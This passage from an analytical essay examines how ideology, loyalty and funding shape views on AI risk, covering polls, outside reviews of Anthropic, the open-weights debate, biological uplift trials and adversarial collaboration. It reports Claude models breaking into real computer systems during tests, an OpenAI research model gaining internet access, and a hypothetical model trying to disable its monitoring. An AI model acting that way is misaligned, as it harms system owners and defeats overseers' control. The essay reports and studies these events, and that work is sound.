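Polls of the public in 2026 show a similar pattern. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults conducted that September.

| | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% |
| Think AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 58% | 44% |
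| Think development should continue because of its benefits | 28% | 40% |

The parties were 10 points apart on the risk and 14 points apart on a pause. With a sample of this size, each gap has a margin of error of at least four points, so voters may not be more divided over a pause than over the danger. Many Trump voters in the poll saw a serious danger but still didn't want a pause.

One reason is competition with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that many Americans, especially Trump voters, want to keep a lead over countries such as China, and that the public is split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. In June, Pew Research Center found a larger gap on this subject, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying it was important to be the leader in AI.

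Concern about China can weaken someone's support for an AI pause in two ways. They may value American leadership for its own sake and think a pause would threaten it. Or they may predict that China would build the dangerous system anyway, so a pause would prevent less harm. Only the prediction could be a distortion, and poll questions about "leadership" don't distinguish the two.

Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, whereas Politico found the public split. In an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control was highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also report in *Most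 Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

#### Trust in governments and companies

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined trust directly, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. People who trusted governments more tended to support slowing AI down, while those who trusted AI companies more tended to oppose it. Both links were much weaker than the link with perceived risk. A person one standard deviation above average in perceived risk was 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI down, compared with 0.16 for trust in government and −0.14 for trust in companies. More conservative people were slightly more supportive of banning advanced AI, but their support for slowing it did not differ significantly.

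The finding about trust in government depends on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, people who trusted governments with AI were less likely to want a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust companies and AI itself. Trust in government went with support for a slowdown only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar levels of trust in companies and AI, and used a broader measure that included whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The adjustment is reasonable, since comparing people who trust companies equally makes the effect of trusting governments easier to see. But the need for it means that some people are more trusting than others in general, and that for many Americans trust in the state and trust in business are not opposites.

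A larger and newer study found even less evidence that politics shapes views on AI regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Neither left–right ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI required regulation, but perceived risk did. Participants also chose between pairs of hypothetical policies. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety ahead of innovation, and ideology did not affect this preference.

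This is good evidence that the world's public does not divide along left-right lines over whether AI needs rules. It is weaker evidence about Americans, since a gap between the parties in one country could disappear in an average of seven countries. People could also agree that AI "requires regulation" while imagining very different laws. Most importantly, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with similar perceptions of risk, so their comparison would have hidden any distortion of those perceptions by ideology.

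Trust in government also depends on who is in office. *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), published by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that 39% of registered voters did not trust the Trump administration at all to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. A progressive who favours regulation in principle might therefore oppose a new AI agency under this president, and a conservative might do the reverse under the next one.

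### Employers and funders

AI researchers also trust some companies more than others, and some parts of government more than others, rather than simply favouring markets or the state. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers how far they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers gave their highest ratings to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. The American public, in contrast, rated the US military among the most trustworthy. These ratings predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

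Loyalty to an employer or a funder, rather than ideology, could also explain a researcher's views. Ideology should affect how a researcher judges companies in general, while loyalty should make them judge their own employer or funder more favorably than a competitor with the same record. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in them, so they could lose money if regulators or the public turn against their employer.

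The existing evidence is mixed on whether an employer's interests shape what its staff think. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign, and AI researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between university and industry researchers over which parts of their work they should share, even though companies have a commercial interest in that question. Some OpenAI employees also gave money to a candidate whom their company's president was spending money to defeat.

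Loyalty is hard to measure because people who distrust a company are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. Surveying the same people before they join and after they leave would be more informative.

Funders can influence which questions researchers ask, as critics of AI Impacts suspect, but knowing who funded a study doesn't always tell us what it will find. The sponsors of the 2019 survey included Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and the Minerva Research Initiative, a programme of the US Department of Defense. Open Philanthropy might have welcomed the finding that 68% of researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority, but the Department of Defense had little reason to welcome the finding that researchers distrusted militaries.

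On this evidence, loyalty is at least as plausible a source of distortion as left–right ideology, particularly in judgements about a named company. Someone could compare the two by showing researchers from several companies the same account of a safety failure, with the company's name varied at random, and recording each researcher's politics and employer. No study of AI safety researchers seems to have done this.

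### What companies did in 2026

Trust in companies should also depend on how they behave, and there is more evidence about this from 2026 than from earlier years. Much of it comes from METR's outside reviews of Anthropic. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's case did not adequately support that claim.

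Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a longer argument about several dangers, including models with harmful goals that testers had missed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from such models was low. But their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, and they thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out harmful goals with confidence. Their agreement is therefore weak support for trusting Anthropic with more capable models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

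Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. A company that cared only about its reputation would have been less likely to let such criticism appear, so this is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could be sure of hearing about blocked reviews. The terms of the November review were better in this respect, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment earlier in the year, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participation was voluntary, so the assessment can't show how a company that refused would compare.

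Trust in a company depends on believing that it is both honest and competent, and the same event can strengthen one belief while weakening the other. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. It found the fourth in August, partly because METR, an outside organisation, had asked to see transcripts. The first search had missed some of the relevant records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The disclosure is evidence of the company's honesty, but the missed case suggests that its checks were weaker than it had thought.

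OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company then paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Pauses cost money, so they are better evidence of trustworthiness than promises. But both pauses were short, the second followed a failure that better precautions might have prevented, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

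In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar ended up 63% and 17% sure that a certain company would release a model that had failed a safety test. Suppose they now learn that the company has paused its training, and they agree that a pause is half as likely from a company that would release such a model as from one that would not. Halving Ruth's odds, from 12 to 7 down to 6 to 7, lowers her probability to about 46%. Halving Omar's, from 4 to 19 down to 2 to 19, lowers his to about 9.5%. A critic who dismisses the pause as a publicity stunt would not change their estimate, which is reasonable only if they would also have thought no worse of the company if it had kept training.

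Several employees resigned and spoke out. Landymore reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". By early October, according to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". People who resign give up pay and influence, and they have seen things that outsiders haven't, so their warnings deserve more weight than those of someone with nothing to lose. But large companies employ thousands of people with varied opinions, and a few would probably resign in protest even from a careful company, so the specific failures they describe are more informative than the number of people who leave.

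OpenAI told Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. As alarm spread after Coxon's departure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. About a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. Outsiders will be better able to judge the companies' sincerity when one of them has to decide whether to delay a profitable model and let a competitor release one first.

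## Open weights

Opinions on whether companies should publish their models' weights don't divide neatly between left and right. A libertarian may support open release because it keeps governments and a few large firms from controlling AI. Someone on the left may support it because it weakens those firms, or oppose it because it lets them avoid responsibility for what they build. A conservative who worries about China may want strong American open models but fear what terrorists could do with them. Loyalty to the AI safety community or the open-source software community is therefore more likely than party loyalty to distort people's judgement on this issue.

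People on each side of the open-weights debate have accused the other of ideology. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that much of the research cited against open models was closer to propaganda than science. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that decisions about release should rest on costs and benefits, "not an ideological commitment" to publishing weights.

### Facts, priors and values

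The case for or against releasing a model depends on six questions, and people disagree about them for different reasons.

| Question | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Fact |
| How much does it add to what people could already do? | Fact, and the choice of comparison |
| Who would misuse it? | Priors, because there are few past cases |
| Do its safeguards survive release? | Fact |
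| How fast do defenders gain? | Priors about companies and governments |
| How much power does closed release give a few companies? | Priors about how they would use it, and values |

Tests can largely settle what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a gap of 6 to 12 months. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports asking several models a routine laboratory question. An expert colleague scored the answers from two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and the answer from Anthropic's closed Opus 5 at 75%. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on safety grounds. One question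 can't measure the gap between open and closed models, but the refusal illustrates how safeguards can block legitimate users.

Predicting who would misuse a model is much harder. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends considering this before release, because nobody can undo a release. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. The more people someone thinks want to cause mass harm and lack only the skill, the more they will fear a model that teaches beginners. Deliberate attacks on that scale are too rare for the record to show how many such people there are.

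Whether safeguards survive release is a technical question. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and that similar problems arise when a company lets customers retrain a closed one. A fair comparison therefore considers the actual weaknesses of both. *Open Technical Problems* adds that nobody knows how well newer safeguards for open models will work, and that companies have little incentive to develop them.

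Predictions about defenders depend more on prior beliefs. Publishing a model gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and defenders benefit only if companies fix their systems and governments respond before attackers act. Someone who thinks institutions are slow will expect attackers to benefit first.

Values matter most in the last question. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open release lets people other than the developer decide what a model may do. They also expect open models to increase competition among firms that build products on them, though not among the few companies that supply the chips. Two people could agree with all of this and still disagree about how much extra risk of a disaster they would accept to prevent a few companies from having so much control.

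### Marginal risk and its limits

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what people could already do without them:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Their method has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this risk exists without open models.
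3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, for two threats. It found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, people had already suffered from them, and good defences were hard to find.

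Some of the paper's authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, so the finding about images went against their employers' interests and is unlikely to be wishful thinking. The finding about software flaws suited those employers better. It rested on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. It also concerned the models of early 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

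Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of these steps. This helped explain why researchers kept failing to address one another's arguments. One researcher might describe a threat in detail without asking how common it already was, while another concentrated on defences. The missing steps didn't make the studies' conclusions false.

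The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right thing to measure. A shared measure at least lets people find out whether they disagree about the size of the risk. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with what is already available.

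#### How small additions become large

The main objection to judging open models by marginal risk is that small increases add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% and each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Ten releases would raise the chance to about 2.6%, but none would add more than 0.24 percentage points, so every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

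Suppose ten models are due to be released with open weights. A developer deciding whether to release one of them should compare the world with and without that model, because withholding it would not stop the other nine releases. A government considering a rule for all developers should compare ten releases with none. Some of the dispute arises because one side is answering the developer's question and the other is answering the government's.

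OpenAI faced the developer's question before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even a version trained to be as dangerous as possible did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered and rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This supports the claim that the release added little risk. The same result would also be expected if successive releases were gradually raising the risk, since gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that on one biology test, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model.

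A comparison on the day of release can also miss later harm, because people may find ways to make a published model more capable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes specifying in advance which events should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation would warn defenders, but the developer could not recall the model.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of. They deliberately left out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people, so a safety researcher who worries mainly about those scenarios could accept everything in the paper and still oppose open release.

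### The charge against the biological misuse studies

The most detailed accusation of bias in this dispute is 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* (2023). It examines a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn checked whether each source the paper cited on biological weapons shows that a chatbot provides something people can't easily find elsewhere. 1a3orn also checked whether each source shows that people are stopped by a lack of information, rather than a lack of materials or practical skill.

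1a3orn concluded that none of the sources passed. Anthropic's warnings relied on data that outsiders could not see. The most-cited experiment asked students to get dangerous information from chatbots, but had no control group using only a search engine. It would have produced alarming results whether or not chatbots made the information easier to get, so its likelihood ratio for the claim that chatbots add to the risk is close to 1. A newer paper, partly by the same researchers, also lacked such a control group.

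1a3orn then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had supported most of the organisations involved. By 1a3orn's count, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where some of the experimenters worked, and at least $5 million to GovAI. 1a3orn suggested that the funder might have wanted the truth and received badly designed studies, which others then exaggerated, or that it might have wanted citations to support a ban it already favoured.

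#### The replies

A co-author of the newer SecureBio paper agreed that a control group would have made it much more rigorous and that it did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk. But the co-author defended the paper's main point, which was about future models. The co-author suggested that anyone confident that AI would not help with biological weapons should also be willing to bet that it would have almost no effect on ordinary biology over the next three to ten years.

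Other readers objected that 1a3orn had blurred the same distinction. The GovAI paper had a footnote explicitly stating that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to this, but thought the paper moved between distant dangers and near-term policies.

One reader who had worked for an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the funder had requested. The reader also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the institute that employed a researcher whom 1a3orn cited on the other side. These are good replies to the suggestion that the funder ordered its conclusions, but they are weaker against a selection effect. A funder that worries about biological misuse will tend to support researchers who share the worry, and those researchers may be slow to notice a missing control group when the results look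 right to them.

1a3orn was therefore right about the experiments but had much less evidence about the motives. Anyone who read the papers could see that control groups were missing, regardless of who funded the work.

### What better-controlled studies found

Researchers have since run studies with control groups. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two, neither of which found that chatbots gave people a significant advantage over the internet in finding dangerous information. OpenAI, which had a commercial reason to welcome this result, ran one of them.

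*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory study so far, a randomized trial. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading closed models with some safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

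The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could not rule out a moderate one.

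Results on computer-based tasks were quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. People who think the main obstacle to misuse is knowledge will find that result more worrying, and those who think it is practical skill will pay more attention to the laboratory trial.

SecureBio has argued for the more worrying interpretation. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, contend that inexperience in the lab is a weak defence. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the records of the Hong trial and found that bad advice from the models partly explained why they hadn't helped novices. Newer models no longer made several of these mistakes.

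SecureBio may have looked harder for flaws because it disliked the result, but the models' mistakes were real. Those mistakes are a reason to expect a larger effect from 2026 models, though only another trial could measure it. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the Hong trial's organisers recommends running such trials every six months and admits that nobody knows whether they overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

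The Hong trial also answers part of 1a3orn's charge. It included the missing control group, and researchers from the AI safety world published a result that gave little support to the case against open models. Its funders included Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Open Philanthropy was not among its named funders, so the trial is only indirect evidence about how that organisation's grantees behave.

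#### How forecasters responded

The trial was a rare chance to see how people respond to unexpected evidence about an AI risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small.

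Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and again estimated the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Most people who thought the trial was relevant should have lowered their estimates, since AI had helped less than they expected. Those who didn't change theirs may reasonably have thought that results from beginners in 2025 reveal little about outbreaks in 2028, particularly as the definition included accidents. The nine who raised their estimates are harder to explain, but they had also seen the other participants' forecasts and three more months of news.

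Parry and colleagues asked participants beforehand how various results would change their estimates. Comparing each person's actual change with their predicted change, and with their politics, would directly test for distortion.

### What researchers think about release

No published survey seems to have compared AI researchers' opinions on open release with their political views. GovAI's *New Survey* reports on a 2023 poll of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, to which 51 of the 92 people invited replied. About 14% disagreed with the statement that companies should publish the weights of powerful models only if they could show that this was safe enough, making it one of the more disputed of the survey's 50 statements.

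That is only about seven people. With so few, we could reliably detect a political difference between them and the other 44 only if it exceeded 1.1 standard deviations. The statement was also easy to accept, because supporters and opponents of openness can both favour safety while disagreeing about how much proof is enough. GovAI, which had published the paper that 1a3orn criticised, chose whom to invite.

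*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. This suggests that experts who agree on a general principle still disagree about bans, but it doesn't show whether politics contributes to the disagreement.

### China and the United States in 2026

According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the leading open models now come from China, and start-ups and research institutions around the world depend on them. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them over the internet, and it exempts technology already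 public through open releases.

DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the rules mainly target the strongest systems. But the rules are not final, and the Chinese company Z.ai publicly released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in the same month, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports. The Straits Times column concludes that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

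The United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical measures by companies to stop competitors from training models on their systems' answers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains why a later ban could have only a limited effect. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to act at other points.

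China's draft rules test a common American argument that an American company might as well publish a model because a similar Chinese one is already available. If China stopped releasing its best models, that argument would weaken and the marginal risk of an American release would rise. Anyone who really relied on the argument should then become more cautious. Someone who supported openness for other reasons would probably drop the argument and keep supporting openness.

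An experiment could test for national loyalty in a similar way. Safety researchers would read the same description of an open model's abilities and safeguards, with the developer randomly described as American or Chinese, and estimate the chance that a terrorist group could misuse the model. The developer's nationality is relevant to questions about spying or censorship, but has little bearing on the risk of terrorist misuse.

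### Who changed position

*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) reports that no open model came close to the best closed ones when GovAI's researchers wrote their 2023 paper. By late 2024, open models were serious competitors. This should have made people less concerned about any one new release, because similar models were already public, but more concerned about open models as a group, which could now do more harm.

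OpenAI's change of position is the best known. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recalls the company's earlier view that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise", which Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, expressed in 2023. OpenAI published gpt-oss two years later. Sutskever had left by then, so he may not have changed his mind even though the company changed its policy. OpenAI had tested the model's risks first, but it also had a commercial reason to compete with popular open models from China, and the release alone can't show which mattered more.

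Meta's reasons are unclear too. In February 2023 it limited its first Llama model to approved researchers and officials, and when copies leaked it tried to have them taken down. Five months later it published the weights of Llama 2. American policy has also changed. The Biden administration asked companies to secure their weights, while the current administration supports domestic open models. China's success with open models came between the two positions, as did the change of president, so the policy change might reflect politics, evidence or both.

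A change of mind is more revealing when it weakens the person's own case. The SecureBio co-author publicly gave up a claim that would have helped SecureBio's case, and 1a3orn softened the essay's conclusion after criticism. Both kept their main positions. They didn't have to give them up, because the criticisms were about the quality of the evidence and not about whether future models would be dangerous.

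Repeating the Hong trial with current models would test both sides again. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected only about 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026. If 25% completed them while the internet group stayed near 5%, people who cited the first trial in favour of openness should become more worried, just as they expected their opponents to become less worried in 2025.

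## Debiasing and adversarial collaboration

Repeating the laboratory trial would give both sides of the open-weights dispute better evidence, but it would help only if they weighed the results fairly. Whether a remedy can make people do that depends on why they disagree. In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar disagreed about a company because they started with different priors, while Ines ignored evidence she disliked. A cure for distortion should change Ines's estimate but not Ruth's or Omar's. Changing their priors would take new evidence or an argument they hadn't met before.

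### Remedies for one person's judgement

One remedy is to imagine that a study had found the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the experiment in which students read two conflicting studies of the death penalty. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking for objectivity did little to stop students from favouring the study they agreed with. Among students who considered the opposite, the bias was no longer detectable, though the groups were small and it may have shrunk rather than vanished.

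Suppose a safety researcher reads that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 12 of 200 tests. The researcher could ask whether the same tests would have seemed convincing if the model had never tried. This question helps counter distortion when judging a study's methods. But trusting every result equally would be a mistake, since some difference in ratings is reasonable.

Paying people for correct answers also shrinks partisan differences. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. When they also paid people a little for admitting they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80%. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna found that encouraging accuracy roughly halved the partisan gap in answers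 about the economy.

Offering people a dollar doesn't teach them the unemployment rate, so much of the gap must have come from answers that they gave out of loyalty and did not fully believe. Payment is less effective against sincere distortion. In the bargaining experiment, people offered money for predicting the judge's award accurately still favoured the side they had been given. Payment also works only when someone can check the answer, so it could improve forecasts of how often companies release models that fail a test, but not forecasts of extinction.

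Having to justify one's views to others can reduce bias or increase it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and gave no single effect size because the results depended so much on the circumstances. People thought more self-critically if they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and sound reasoning and whose views they did not know. They tended to move towards the audience's views if they knew them, and to defend their own position more firmly if they had already committed to it. A researcher at a safety organisation usually knows what colleagues and funders think, as does an economist at a libertarian think tank. Review by colleagues may therefore strengthen the bias they share.

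Blind analysis hides the results from researchers until they have settled their methods, so they can't steer towards a result they would welcome. Physicists have used it for decades, and MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt it in *Blind Analysis*. A colleague might add a secret number to every measurement or scramble the labels on the data. The researchers then decide which cases to exclude and which statistical model to use before they see the unaltered data. A team testing AI models could settle what counts as an attempt to evade monitoring before learning which company's model produced which transcript.

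The case for blind analysis rests more on logic and on examples from physics than on experiments. There is better evidence for a similar practice in medicine, blinding the people who assess patients' outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) examined trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others did not. Those who knew exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Blinding addresses only distortion and cannot correct a biased choice of what to study.

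Another proposal is to have people describe an opponent's view accurately enough that the opponent accepts the description. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested a version in 2011, the ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to pass as a believer in the opposite ideology. Preparing for the test could change someone's prior, since a libertarian who has to make the case for licensing AI developers may find an argument they had missed. But there is little evidence that passing it improves anyone's judgement, and a person can recite every criticism of a company and still refuse to believe any of them.

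### How adversarial collaboration works

Adversarial collaboration combines several of these remedies. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out a procedure for it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a well-known error. People who read a description of Linda, a politically active woman, often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if people instead estimated how many of 100 such women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Kahneman doubted it, and Mellers arbitrated.

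Clark and Tetlock (2023), in *Adversarial Collaboration: The Next Science Reform*, put more weight on describing the other side fairly. Combining the two accounts gives roughly these steps:

1. Each side describes the other's position until the other side accepts the description.
2. Both choose an arbiter who has no stake in the result.
3. They design a test that both consider fair. Each side records which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret a result it did not expect.
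4. The arbiter controls the data and keeps the record of predictions.
5. Each side may propose a further experiment, because people tend to think of new objections when they dislike a result.
6. They publish together whatever the outcome, with separate comments on anything they still dispute.

Recording predictions works against distortion because people find it harder to dismiss a test after calling it fair. The results can also change priors, since both sides agreed in advance that the results would be relevant evidence.

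The method succeeded in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, again with Mellers as arbiter, and published *Income and Emotional Well-being* in 2023. They realised that the questions in the 2010 study could barely distinguish happy people from very happy ones, so it had mostly measured unhappiness. They therefore predicted that Killingsworth's data would show a plateau only among the least happy people, and it did, in about the bottom fifth. Both accepted that this explained the two findings and that each side had been partly right.

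In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) examined whether conservatives resist evidence more than liberals, whether extremists on both sides resist it more than moderates, or whether ideology makes no difference. The researchers, who held opposing views, listed 44 existing measures of rigid thinking but agreed on only one, which was how far people change their minds after reading evidence. They then tested political statements and information sources on 2,012 people to find a set that favoured neither side.

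In the main studies, people rated the accuracy of a statement from 0 to 100, read evidence for it, and rated it again. The statement favored either the left or the right, chosen at random. One person might read that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another that state economies do better under Republican governors.

Most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points on average and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. Across both studies (6,181 people), those one standard deviation more conservative than average moved about one point less, and those one standard deviation more extreme moved 1 to 1.5 points less. The link with conservatism was more consistent for social than for economic views, so Bowes and colleagues suggest that moderate libertarians might be the most flexible, but they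 did not test this.

The opponents agreed on all these numbers and that the effects were very small, but they disagreed about which theory the numbers supported. Some thought that a small but repeated difference showed that conservatives are more rigid, and others thought that a difference so close to zero showed that the two sides are alike. They had deliberately not decided beforehand how large a difference would have to be to matter, so both readings remained open. The measure also treats a larger change of mind as better, which is a weakness because someone who moves 20 points after reading a short claim attributed to a university may just be gullible.

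### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used adversarial collaboration to study the dispute over AI risk. Experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had barely persuaded each other, and critics suggested that they had not argued long enough or had not understood one another. The institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive attempt by 22 people to understand and persuade each other.

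The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group, during which they summarised each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world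 economy.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
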